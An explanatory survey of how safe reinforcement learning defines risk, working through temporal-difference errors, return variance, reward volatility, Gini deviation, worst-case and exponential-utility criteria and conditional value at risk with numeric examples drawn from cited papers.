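# How reinforcement learning defines risk: temporal-difference errors, uncertain rewards and error states

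## What a reinforcement learner optimises and what can go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers have applied it to robots, driving, medicine and finance, where a wrong action can do serious damage. The subfield of safe reinforcement learning deals with such cases. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints also matters, during learning, after it, or both.

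"Risk" has several meanings in this literature. One family of definitions measures it by temporal-difference errors, the gaps between the agent's prediction at one step and its updated prediction at the next. Another measures it by uncertainty in a single reward, in the sum of rewards over a whole run, or in the agent's knowledge of the reward function. A third measures it by the probability that the agent ever enters an error state, which the designer has marked as one to avoid.

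### The decision problem

All three build on the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. At time t the agent is in state S_t and takes action A_t, then receives the reward R_{t+1} and moves to state S_{t+1}. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so a state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

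The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it two roles. It keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite when the interaction never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours early rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting also reduces the weight of later harm. With the same γ, delaying a penalty by 100 steps reduces its weight to about 37 per cent of what it was.

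Chance in the environment, and sometimes in the policy itself, makes the return differ from run to run. The value of a state is the average over those runs, V^π(s) = E[G_t | S_t = s], where E stands for the expected value under policy π. The value of a state and an action together, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value. García and Fernández call this objective risk-neutral, because it ignores everything about the distribution of returns except the mean. (They also use "return" for the expected sum itself, a habit that can confuse readers who move between papers.)

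### The temporal-difference error

The agent rarely knows the transition probabilities or the reward function in advance, so it has to estimate values from experience. It could wait until a run ends and use the return it actually got. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, needs only one step, and it rests on a property of the return that follows directly from the definition:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}

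Taking the expected value of both sides gives an equation that the true values must satisfy:

V^π(s) = E[R_{t+1} + γV^π(S_{t+1}) | S_t = s]

The agent has only an estimate V. After each step it can compare the two sides for the one transition it has just seen, and the difference is the TD error:

δ_t = R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t)

The error is positive when the step went better than predicted and negative when it went worse. The agent then adds a fraction α of the error, where α is the step size, to its estimate: V(S_t) ← V(S_t) + αδ_t.

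Suppose the agent values the current state at 10, receives a reward of 2 and arrives in a state it values at 5, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. It now has reason to predict 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. The TD error is 6.5 − 10 = −3.5, and the new estimate is 10 + 0.1 × (−3.5) = 9.65. If exactly the same transition happens again, the error shrinks to −3.15.

The same rule works for the values of actions. In Q-learning, the best-known version, the agent replaces V(S_{t+1}) with the highest estimated Q among the actions available in the next state.

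When the agent uses a neural network, two definitions of the TD error can disagree. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, point out that Richard Sutton's 1988 paper, the first to formalise the TD error, described it in both ways. The explicit version is the formula above. The implicit version is the change that the update makes to the prediction, divided by the step size. In the example it is (9.65 − 10)/0.1 = −3.5, the same as the explicit error. The two are always equal when the agent keeps its values in a table, but they can differ when it computes values from features, the numbers that describe a state and action. For a linear function and a single update, Rojas and Lee show that the implicit error equals the explicit one times the squared length of the feature vector. If that squared length were 2, the implicit error in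 the example would be −7. In their experiments on the Atari game Breakout, the gap was wider for a network of 6.7 million parameters than for one of 0.4 million, and it narrowed as learning converged. Deep reinforcement learning uses the explicit version by default, but anyone who measures risk by the size of TD errors has to choose between the two.

### A good average can hide a bad run

García and Fernández reproduce a 1994 example by Matthias Heger with three states and two policies. Policy π has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and policy μ one of 310 + 2γ, so an agent that maximises expected return chooses π. However, the worst run under π returns only 44 + 2γ, while every run under μ returns 310 + 2γ. The agent therefore gains one unit on average but risks a return 266 units lower than μ guarantees.

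Whether that is a mistake depends on the application. An operator who repeats the task thousands of times and cares only about the total should prefer π, but one with a single expensive machine may well not.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that maximising expected return does not by itself account for the safety of intermediate decisions or for the dangers of exploration. Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, in order to learn about them. In a common textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 per fall, and picks a random action one time in ten. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest route, which runs along the edge and is optimal for an agent that has stopped exploring. This agent is still exploring, so its random moves keep taking it over the cliff.

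### Noise and ignorance

An agent can be unsure of an outcome for two reasons. Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is randomness that more data cannot remove. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists its sources in reinforcement learning as random rewards, random transitions, and randomness in the policy that feeds into the targets of TD learning. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from too little data and shrinks with experience.

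A slot machine that pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has random payouts, and a player who doesn't know the odds is also uncertain about the average payout. The standard deviation of a single payout stays at 0.5 however long anyone plays, but the standard error of the player's estimate of the average falls to about 0.05 after 100 plays and 0.005 after 10,000.

*EUBRL* (2025) includes a direct measure of the agent's ignorance. The agent keeps a set of possible models of the environment, each weighted by how plausible it is. Its ignorance is the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of the models' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. Suppose there are two equally plausible models, one predicting that an action always leads left and the other that it always leads right. The averaged prediction is fifty-fifty, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's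 own prediction has an entropy of 0. The difference is 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is ignorance. If both models instead predict fifty-fifty, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each model's own prediction. The difference is then 0, because all the uncertainty is noise.

TD errors mix the two. If the state from the earlier example leads with equal probability to a state correctly valued at 5 or one correctly valued at 15, its true value is 11. An agent that still estimates 10 gets errors of −3.5 and +5.5, which average +1, and it can remove that average error by learning. Once the estimate reaches 11, the average error is zero, but the individual errors are still −4.5 and +4.5, and further learning won't shrink them.

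An agent that confuses noise with ignorance can stop exploring. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the classic example, in which designers reward an agent for finding things it cannot predict and then place a television showing random images in its environment. The images never become predictable, so the agent stays in front of the screen. Noise and ignorance are also harder to tell apart in large models than in the slot machine example, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent work that questions whether they can be cleanly separated in such models at all.

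Whether a danger comes from the agent's ignorance or from chance determines what can be done about it. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a mapping of 72 papers from 2017 to 2022, uses the example of an agent that falls into a hole. If the environment is deterministic, the danger lasts only until the agent learns what its actions lead to, and with enough experience it can avoid the hole completely. If the agent sometimes slips at random, knowledge alone does not remove the danger, and the agent can only choose actions that make a fall less likely or less harmful.

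### Harm that the reward leaves out

The other distinction is whether the reward function itself penalises accidents. In the helicopter task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, which García and Fernández discuss, a crash brought a large negative reward. An agent therefore had to crash less to score well, whether or not its designers had considered safety separately.

García and Fernández also describe a grid world, taken from Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki's 2005 work, where this does not hold. The agent receives 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else. Some squares are error states, which end the run but carry no penalty, so entering one earns the same 0 as moving to an ordinary empty square. The return reflects the agent's failure to reach the goal but not any damage, so a run that ends in an error state gets the same return as one in which the agent wanders about and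 never arrives.

Such omissions can be oversights, or they can be deliberate because a designer may prefer to handle safety separately from the task. Murphy discusses the oversights as misspecified rewards, where an agent maximises the reward it was given but the result is not what the user wanted. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an agent rewarded for making paper clips turns the whole world into a paper clip factory because nobody specified the constraints.

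Any measure computed from rewards alone has the same gaps as the rewards. This includes return variance, the spread of returns around their mean, and measures based on TD errors. Error-state risk, the probability of ever entering an error state, does not depend on the reward in this way, but someone must first specify which states count as errors.

### How García and Fernández divide the field

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into two branches. One changes what the agent optimises, and the other keeps the usual objective but changes how the agent explores.

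| Branch | Group | What the methods do |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent optimises | Worst-case criterion | Choose the policy whose worst outcome is best |
| | Risk-sensitive criterion | Subtract a weighted risk term from the expected return, or apply an exponential function to the return |
| | Constrained criterion | Maximise expected return while keeping another quantity within a limit |
| | Other criteria | Borrow measures from finance |
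| How the agent explores | External knowledge | Give the agent initial knowledge, demonstrations or a teacher's advice |
| | Risk-directed exploration | Use a risk measure to change how often the agent tries each action |

The two branches classify methods by where risk enters them, but do not define risk. Both include methods that use TD errors, for example. Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier built TD errors into the objective in 2002, whereas Clement Gehring and Doina Precup used them in 2013 to guide exploration, through a measure called controllability that is high where TD errors are small. Error-state risk and return variance are in the same group, although their values can differ greatly for the same policy.

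The two branches also overlap somewhat, as García and Fernández acknowledge. Changing the objective changes exploration too, and controllability would move to the objective branch if a designer imposed it as a constraint. The division is still useful because the aims differ. Most methods that change the objective aim to produce a safe policy by the end of training, and many of them tolerate accidents along the way. Methods that change exploration try to reduce accidents during training, although a risk measure that the agent has to learn offers little protection in the early steps.

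Reinforcement learning has no agreed definition of risk. García and Fernández wrote in 2015 that finding risk metrics which generalise easily to arbitrary domains was "still an open issue". In 2023 Villalobos-Arias and colleagues reported that "there appears no general definition of risk" in the safe reinforcement learning literature, and proposed one of their own. García and Fernández also found that methods with different notions of risk mostly pursue different safety objectives and so arrive at different "safe" policies, which makes it hard to design a benchmark that would test them all.

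## Risk as the spread of rewards and returns

"Reward uncertainty" can mean noise in a single reward, the spread of the whole return, or ignorance of the reward function. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for noise in a single reward, where the agent knows its state and has chosen its action but the reward still depends on chance. Most work on variance concerns the spread of the return, including *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2013). *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues, 2019) adds another quantity, the variance of rewards from one step to the next.

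These quantities can differ even when the rewards look alike. Suppose an agent collects ten undiscounted rewards, each either 2 or 10, with an average of 6.

| How the rewards arise | Variance of one reward, given state and action | Variance from step to step | Variance of the ten-step return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 10 alternate on a fixed schedule | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| A coin toss that the agent sees before acting sets each reward | 0 | 16 | 160 |
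| A coin toss after the agent acts sets each reward | 16 | 16 | 160 |

None of the columns measures the agent's ignorance, which can also distort its estimate of the variance. If one run in 100 ends in a large loss, an agent has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no such loss in 100 runs, and its estimate of the variance will then be far too low. Bisi and colleagues call the danger from ignorance "model risk" and the danger from noise "inherent risk". They deal with model risk by limiting how far each update can change the policy, whereas *EUBRL* measures it.

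### Return variance and its recursion

The return variance of a state is the expected squared distance between the return and its mean under a fixed policy:

Var^π(s) = E[(G_t − V^π(s))² | S_t = s]

An agent could estimate it by running the policy many times from every state, but a recursion makes this unnecessary. Matthew Sobel derived it in 1982 for discounted problems, and Tamar and colleagues extended it to tasks that end. It starts from the identity behind TD learning, G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}, with both sides squared:

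G_t² = R_{t+1}² + 2γR_{t+1}G_{t+1} + γ²G_{t+1}²

Let M(s) be the second moment, the expected value of G_t² from state s. If the reward r(s) depends only on the current state, as Tamar and colleagues assume, taking expected values gives

M(s) = r(s)² + 2γr(s)E[V(S_{t+1})] + γ²E[M(S_{t+1})]

and the variance is the second moment minus the squared mean, Var(s) = M(s) − V(s)².

For a two-state example, take γ = 1. In state B the agent receives 4 and then either stays in B or finishes, with equal probability. In state A it receives 2, then moves to B one time in four and otherwise finishes. The equations for B are:

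V(B) = 4 + ½V(B), so V(B) = 8

M(B) = 16 + 2 × 4 × ½ × 8 + ½M(B), so M(B) = 96

The variance of B is therefore 96 − 64 = 32. For A:

V(A) = 2 + ¼ × 8 = 4

M(A) = 4 + 2 × 2 × ¼ × 8 + ¼ × 96 = 36

The variance of the return from A is 36 − 16 = 20. A run can visit B any number of times, so nobody could list all the possible returns, but two equations per state are enough to calculate the variance.

An equation for the variance itself also exists, but it is not linear. The equations for V and M are, which lets the agent learn both by TD methods. With γ = 1, it computes the usual TD error after each step and a second error for M:

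r(s)² + 2r(s)V(s′) + M(s′) − M(s)

where s′ is the next state. Tamar and colleagues proved that this method converges when the estimates are linear functions of features, and so does a variant that fits a whole batch of runs by least squares. Because the agent approximates V and M separately, though, the difference M − V² can come out negative. This happened in two states of a 30-state chain on which they fitted V with a straight line and M with a quadratic. They corrected it by adding a constraint to the fit.

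Tamar and colleagues ran their main experiment in Pinball, a continuous maze in which a ball must get past sharp-edged obstacles that it bounces off. The state is the ball's position and velocity, each action pushes the ball in one of four directions, and random noise disturbs its velocity. The reward is −1 per step until the ball reaches the target, so the variance of the return is the variance of the travel time. After training a near-optimal policy, they estimated the standard deviation of the return across the maze from 3,000 runs. For comparison, they sampled 500 runs from each point of a grid, 1,250,000 in all. They compared the two resulting maps by eye and gave no error figure.

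The value of a position depended roughly linearly on its distance from the target, but the standard deviation of its return did not. The return varied more from an area near the top of the maze, just before the first turn, than from the point farthest from the target, which the value function alone would not have shown. Tamar and colleagues left open how an agent should use a map of these standard deviations to improve its policy.

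### Variance from step to step

A bank that checks its trading positions every day cares about daily swings as well as the total at the end of the year. Bisi and colleagues therefore define reward volatility as

ν² = E[(R − J)²]

where R is the reward at a step drawn from the agent's runs, with later steps weighted less by the discount factor, and J is the mean reward under the same weighting.

Bisi and colleagues proved that the return variance is never larger than ν²/(1 − γ)², where ν² is the volatility. Reducing volatility far enough therefore also limits return variance, although with γ = 0.99 the bound is 10,000 times the volatility. The return variance equals the bound only when each run gives the same reward at every step. Return variance does not limit volatility in turn, since a share price can move wildly during the day and close where it opened. The paper gives an example with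 two deterministic routes whose returns are equal. The rewards on one swing ten times as widely as on the other, so its volatility is 100 times as high, but both return variances are zero. If the more volatile route had even a slightly higher return, an agent that weighs mean return against return variance would always take it, while an agent that weighs mean return against volatility might not.

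Volatility is also easier to optimise because it satisfies a linear equation like the one for ordinary values. Bisi and colleagues could therefore adapt a standard training method that keeps each policy update small. In a simulated portfolio task, reducing volatility gave nearly the same trade-off between mean return and return variance as an algorithm designed for return variance. It gave a better trade-off between mean return and volatility. When they trained agents on daily prices of the S&P 500 share index from the 1980s to 2019, their method outperformed a simpler one that applies an exponential function to each reward.

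In *An Alternative to Variance*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) object to using volatility in place of return variance. In their maze example, an agent follows a completely predictable path to a goal worth 10, and the variance of its rewards is 10. These figures fit a path of ten steps at −1 each, then the goal. Raising the goal reward to 20 raises the variance to about 36.4, although the return is as certain as before. An agent that penalises volatility may then avoid the goal because its reward is so large. This objection is serious for a robot whose designer wanted a reliable total, but it does not apply to a trading desk that wants to avoid swings for their own sake.

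### Entropy and expected reward

Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the risk of a single action during learning. Her formula combines the unpredictability of where the action leads with the reward expected immediately:

Risk(s, a) = λH(s, a) − (1 − λ) E[R | s, a] / max_b |E[R | s, b]|

H is the entropy of the next state. The fraction divides the action's expected immediate reward by the largest absolute expected reward of any action available in that state, so it lies between −1 and 1. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

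The agent then combines safety with long-run value:

U(s, a) = p(1 − Risk(s, a)) + (1 − p)Q(s, a)

The agent picks actions at random, with higher probability for higher U. The weight p sets how much immediate risk affects its choice. Law leaves the Q-values unchanged, so the agent can explore cautiously without distorting its estimates of long-run return.

Entropy depends on how many outcomes are possible and how probable they are, but not on how bad they are. Suppose λ is 0.5, entropy is in bits, and three actions are available. The first leads to a safe square for certain, with a reward of 0, and has a risk of 0. The second leads with equal probability to either of two safe squares, also with a reward of 0, and has a risk of 0.5. The third leads off a cliff for certain, with a reward of −1, and also has a risk of 0.5. The second and third actions therefore have the same risk, although only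 the third is harmful, and the agent can tell them apart only by their Q-values.

Law tested the method in two 20-by-20 grid worlds, one with a cliff close to the agent's route and one with the cliff farther away. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling off the cliff, and 0 for every other step. Each move had a one-in-five chance of going in the wrong direction. She set λ to 0.5, used a version of the formula that looks two steps ahead, and averaged the results over 20 runs of 100 episodes each.

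When the agent already knew the transition probabilities and rewards, intermediate values of p worked best. With p = 1, it considered only immediate risk and wandered for about 40,000 steps per episode, and roughly 70 per cent of its training episodes still ended in a fall. With p = 0.6, it scored higher than agents that used Q-values alone or that favoured actions they had tried rarely or not recently. In experiments with the learning algorithm Sarsa, the exception was the nearby cliff when the agent had to learn the probabilities and rewards. That is the hardest case for safety, because the danger is close and the agent does not yet know about it. Having to learn the probabilities and rewards also roughly doubled the episodes the agent needed to reach the same training score.

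### When lower variance is the worse choice

Designers often have an agent maximise the mean return minus k times the variance of the return, where k sets the aversion to risk. This rule can reject an option that never pays less than the alternative and sometimes pays more. For example, suppose the agent must choose between a certain 10 and a gamble that pays 10 or 30 with equal probability. The gamble has a mean of 20 and a variance of 100, so with k = 0.2 it scores 20 − 20 = 0. The certain payment has no variance and scores 10, so the agent chooses it.

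The result also depends on the units. If the designer divides all the payments by ten, the certain payment scores 1 and the gamble scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so the agent now chooses the gamble. Luo and colleagues point out that multiplying rewards by c multiplies the mean by c but the variance by c², so rescaling can change which policy is optimal. The designer has to choose k again whenever the units change.

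Law also criticizes variance for treating unexpectedly good outcomes like unexpectedly bad ones and for sometimes understating rare disasters. Suppose another gamble pays 20 except one time in 10,000, when the agent loses 980. Its mean is 19.9 and its variance is almost exactly 100, so it scores about the same as the gamble that never pays less than 10.

Over several steps, the agent may even turn down rewards to reduce variance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that a decision maker who has been lucky early on may seek losses later to bring the total back towards its mean. In one of their examples, the agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. If the designer requires zero variance, the agent accepts the extra 1 after receiving 0 and refuses it after receiving 1, so that its total is always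 1.

In this example, the best action depends on the rewards the agent has already received, even though its state is the same. An agent that limits the variance of its return therefore has to keep track of past rewards, which ordinary reinforcement learning can ignore because they do not affect which action has the highest expected future return.

An agent with a limit on variance may also have to choose at random. Suppose action a always gives a reward of 0, action b gives a reward with a mean and variance of 1, and the limit on variance is 0.5. An agent that always picks the same action can only pick a, so it gets no reward. An agent that picks b a quarter of the time and a otherwise gets an average reward of 0.25 with a variance of about 0.44, which is within the limit.

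### The difficulty of finding the best policy

Computing the variance of a given policy takes one extra equation per state, but finding the best policy under a variance limit is much harder. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has at least a given mean and at most a given variance. No algorithm can therefore solve every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

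Their proof turns a known hard problem into a decision problem for the agent. The hard problem is to determine whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. In the agent's version, half of all runs end immediately with a total of 0. In the other half, the agent goes through the list and chooses whether to gain or lose each amount. The variance of the return is zero only if these runs also total 0, which requires the gains and losses to cancel. Any method that could always tell whether zero variance is possible would therefore solve the number problem.

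The difficulty in this proof comes from large numbers. If rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, the agent can include its total reward so far in the state, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an algorithm that checks whether some policy reaches an exact target mean within a variance limit. The algorithm's running time grows with the size of the largest reward, not just with the number of digits needed to write it. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give a method for approximating the whole trade-off between mean and variance. But for policies that depend only on the time and the current state, the problem stays hard even when all the rewards are small.

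Some particular problems can still have useful algorithms despite the worst-case hardness. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives one for undiscounted tasks that go on forever, and it finds the best policy after a finite number of iterations. It uses a substitute problem that replaces the mean in the variance formula with a fixed number y. The expected squared distance from y is smallest when y equals the true mean, so searching over y leads back to the original problem. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, the setting of the hardness proof. It describes such tasks as common, giving portfolio selection and inventory management as examples, and says that no efficient approach had existed for them.

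### Variation the agent can see coming

Variance may be the wrong thing to reduce, even with better algorithms. Vadori and colleagues argue that it mixes changes the agent can foresee with real surprises. In their example, the environment is in one of two equally likely states, chosen at random at each step, and the agent sees the current state before acting. Policy 1 receives a reward of 2 in one state and 10 in the other. Policy 2 receives 4 and 8 in the same states, plus noise with mean 0 and variance σ².

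Both policies average 6 per step. The variance per step is 16 for policy 1 and 4 + σ² for policy 2, so when σ² is below 12, policy 1 is riskier by this measure and an agent that minimises variance chooses policy 2. But policy 2 can lose any amount if its noise is normally distributed, while policy 1 never receives less than 2.

A variance penalty can lower the agent's mean reward even without noise. If σ is 0, the agent gets the highest mean reward by taking 4 in one state and 10 in the other, for a mean of 7 and a variance of 9 per step. Policy 2 has a mean of 6 and a variance of 4. With k above 0.2, the agent prefers policy 2 and gives up 2 in every good state, although it could see the exact reward for each action.

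Vadori and colleagues split the return into its mean, a predictable part and a "chaotic" part. The predictable part reflects which states the agent passes through. The chaotic part adds up the surprises, the differences between each reward and its expected value given the state and action:

Σ γ^t (R_{t+1} − E[R_{t+1} | S_t, A_t])

The chaotic variance is the variance of the discounted sum of surprises, multiplied by a constant that sets the aversion to risk. It is 0 for policy 1 and proportional to σ² for policy 2. Surprises at different steps are uncorrelated, so the variance of the sum is the sum of their variances, each weighted by γ^{2t}. The agent therefore gains nothing by deliberately taking losses after good luck. In undiscounted tasks that end, it can use ordinary Q-learning if it keeps a running average of the reward for each state and action and subtracts a penalty for the squared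 surprise.

Vadori and colleagues tested agents in a small grid world where half of all moves went in a random direction. Agents with a stronger aversion to chaotic variance kept farther from a square with a penalty of 20, and accepted a loss of 6 to do so. Vadori and colleagues also simulated an investor who could buy a risk-free asset, a stock or neither. As aversion increased, the investor that penalised chaotic variance moved money from the stock to the risk-free asset. The investor that penalised ordinary variance stopped buying either asset, because the risk-free rate also changed between states, even though the investor always knew the rate in advance.

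Chaotic variance also has a serious gap, because it can miss risk when rewards are delayed. Suppose a gamble sends the agent to a state called "won" or one called "lost", and the payment arrives a step later. The payment is certain given the state, so the chaotic variance is 0, but the return is as uncertain as if the agent had been paid at once. A robot that slips now and breaks a step later would show no chaotic variance either. Vadori and colleagues name delayed rewards as future work. For now, the measure suits tasks in which each action's consequences arrive immediately, as in their stock example.

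### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues keep the spread of the whole return as their target but measure it differently. The Gini deviation of a random quantity X is half the expected distance between two independent draws X₁ and X₂:

D[X] = ½E[|X₁ − X₂|]

Variance is half the expected squared distance. Without the square, doubling the rewards doubles the Gini deviation, so changing the units no longer changes which policy is best. (Luo and colleagues also state that variance is at least √3 times the Gini deviation. That inequality holds for the standard deviation, not the variance. A number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of about 0.083 and a Gini deviation of about 0.167.)

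Gini deviation can also keep an agent from rejecting a better gamble. The smaller of two draws equals their average minus half the distance between them, so E[X] − D[X] is the expected value of the smaller draw. If one option never yields less than another, the expected value of its smaller draw is at least as high. An agent that maximises E[X] − λD[X] therefore never prefers the worse option when λ is between 0 and 1. In the choice between a certain 10 and a gamble on 10 or 30, the gamble's Gini deviation is 5, so the agent would reject it only if λ were above 2.

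Luo and colleagues trained agents by sampling a batch of runs, sorting them by return and adjusting the policy to raise the returns' mean and lower their Gini deviation. In their maze, a short route crossed a square that paid −15, −1 or 13 at random, averaging −1, and a slightly longer route avoided it. With a goal reward of 20, an agent that penalised return variance learned the safe route well. When they raised the goal reward to 40, all variance-based methods did worse, even though the safe route's return was still certain. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the methods' use of squared returns, which makes learning unstable when rewards are large.

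The difference was larger in a simulated moon landing. A successful landing gave a reward of 100, and landing on the right half of the ground added random noise with a standard deviation of 90 to the reward. None of the variance-based methods learned to land reliably. The Gini agent received about as much reward as an agent that ignored risk, and landed on the left more often. In three simulated robot tasks, it also received more reward and spent less time in noisy regions than the methods that penalised return variance.

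These experiments show that the method learns to avoid noise that averages to zero. They do not test whether it prevents large losses, since Gini deviation, like variance, counts unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones. The method also needs several complete runs for each update, which would be expensive on a physical robot.

A follow-up, *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025), reports that the 2023 method used a biased estimate of how the policy should change, so the earlier results reflect that estimate rather than exact optimisation of Gini deviation. The follow-up compares several other measures, including the semi-deviation, which is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean and so ignores returns above the mean. Doubling the returns doubles the semi-deviation but quadruples its square, the semi-variance, so the semi-variance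 brings back the problem with units. The semi-deviation still measures shortfall from the option's own mean, so it counts the payment of 10 in the gamble on 10 or 30 as a bad outcome, although the alternative never pays more than 10.

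## Measures that count bad outcomes more than good ones

Two gambles can have the same mean and variance even though most people would treat them very differently. Suppose one returns 16 or 4 with equal probability, and the other returns 12 with probability 0.9 and −8 with probability 0.1. Both have a mean of 10 and a variance of 36, so an agent that penalises variance is indifferent between them, however large the penalty. An agent that penalises Gini deviation instead prefers the gamble that can lose, because its Gini deviation is 1.8, compared with 3 for the other.

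Downside measures give bad returns more weight than good ones. Most replace the mean return with a lower number called the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed return that the agent treats as equal in value to the uncertain one.

### The worst case

The most cautious choice is to judge a policy by the worst return it can produce, which is 4 for the even gamble and −8 for the rare-loss gamble. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a version of Q-learning for this criterion. Heger worked with costs, and García and Fernández write the rule for rewards:

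Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), R_{t+1} + γ max_{a′} Q̂(S_{t+1}, a′) )

The rule has no step size, so the estimate falls at once to any lower target. It never rises again, so the agent has to start with estimates that are too high. Suppose it starts at 20 for both gambles. The estimate for the even gamble falls to 4 the first time the agent draws a 4. The estimate for the rare-loss gamble falls to 12 and stays there until the first loss, and the agent has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no loss in ten tries. Until then, it may rate the rare-loss gamble as the safer one. A single false low reading from a faulty sensor would also lower an estimate permanently.

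The criterion ignores probability, so the rare-loss gamble would still be worth −8 even if the loss of 8 happened once in a million draws. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested Heger's rule in 2003 in a cliff world with random transitions, using an agent that always chose the action it rated highest. He found that the agent was extremely pessimistic and that this could do more harm than good. Gaskett's compromise values the next state by a weighted mix of the agent's best and worst next actions. With equal weights, the agent was about as pessimistic as under Heger's rule, although it sometimes reached the goal.

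Heger also proposed a milder criterion that ignores the lowest returns if their total probability is below a chosen level. With a level of 5 per cent, the rare-loss gamble is still worth −8. With a level of 20 per cent it is worth 12, three times as much as the even gamble, and it would be worth 12 even if the possible loss were 8,000.

### Exponential utility

Ronald Howard and James Matheson proposed a smoother criterion for Markov decision processes in 1972:

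U_β = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

When β is negative, exp(βG) is largest for the lowest returns, so they get more weight in the average. With β = −0.1, the even gamble gives an average of (0.202 + 0.670)/2 = 0.436. Taking the logarithm and dividing by −0.1 gives a certainty equivalent of 8.30. The rare-loss gamble gives an average of 0.9 × 0.301 + 0.1 × 2.226 = 0.494 and a certainty equivalent of 7.06. The loss has a probability of only 0.1 but contributes 45 per cent of that sum.

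For β close to zero, U_β is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance. This approximation gives 8.2 for both gambles, so the difference between 8.30 and 7.06 comes entirely from features of the distributions that variance does not measure. If the return is normally distributed, the approximation is exact and exponential utility is equivalent to a variance penalty.

The parameter β sets the degree of caution. U_β approaches the mean as β approaches zero, and the worst case as β goes to minus infinity. At β = −1 the gambles are already worth 4.69 and −5.70. Like the weight on variance, β depends on the units of reward, so a designer who divides all rewards by ten has to multiply β by ten to keep the same preferences.

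Discounting can also make the best action in a state depend on how long the run has lasted. Because G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}, the agent applies β to the next reward but only βγ to the return after it. With γ = 0.9, its aversion to risk ten steps ahead is 35 per cent of its aversion now. Without discounting, β stays the same throughout. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) studies this undiscounted setting for tasks with no fixed end.

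Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, gave the time-dependent policies as one reason to look for another method. They also wrote that nobody could formulate a model-free algorithm for exponential utility, one that learns from samples without knowing the transition probabilities. Vivek Borkar's *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control* (2002) presented a counterpart of Q-learning for finite Markov chains and proved that it converges.

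### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst X per cent of outcomes, for a chosen X. When X is 10, CVaR is 4 for the even gamble and −8 for the rare-loss gamble, the same as each gamble's worst case.

Which gamble CVaR ranks as riskier depends on the fraction the designer chooses. The worst half of the rare-loss gamble contains all of the losses and some of the wins, so its CVaR is (0.1 × (−8) + 0.4 × 12)/0.5 = 8. The even gamble's CVaR is still 4. The two gambles tie at a fraction of 25 per cent, and the agent prefers the rare-loss gamble at any larger fraction below 100 per cent.

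Estimating CVaR for a small fraction of outcomes takes a lot of data, because out of 1,000 runs, 100 fall in the worst 10 per cent and only 10 in the worst 1 per cent. CVaR also doesn't reflect how good the outcomes outside the tail are, so raising the better outcome of the even gamble from 16 to 1,000 leaves its 10 per cent CVaR at 4.

### Giving negative surprises more weight

Neuneier and Mihatsch build caution into the learning rule. The agent computes the ordinary Q-learning TD error δ, then multiplies it by 1 − κ if it is positive and by 1 + κ if it is negative, where κ lies between −1 and 1. Setting κ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. Positive values make the agent cautious, and negative values make it seek risk.

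In the first TD example, an error of −3.5 lowered the estimate from 10 to 9.65. With κ = 0.5, the agent multiplies that error by 1.5, and the estimate falls to 9.475. An error of +3.5 would raise the estimate from 10 to only 10.175.

The estimate stops drifting when the weighted errors average zero. For a gamble with a single payment X, the resting value v satisfies

(1 − κ) E[max(X − v, 0)] = (1 + κ) E[max(v − X, 0)]

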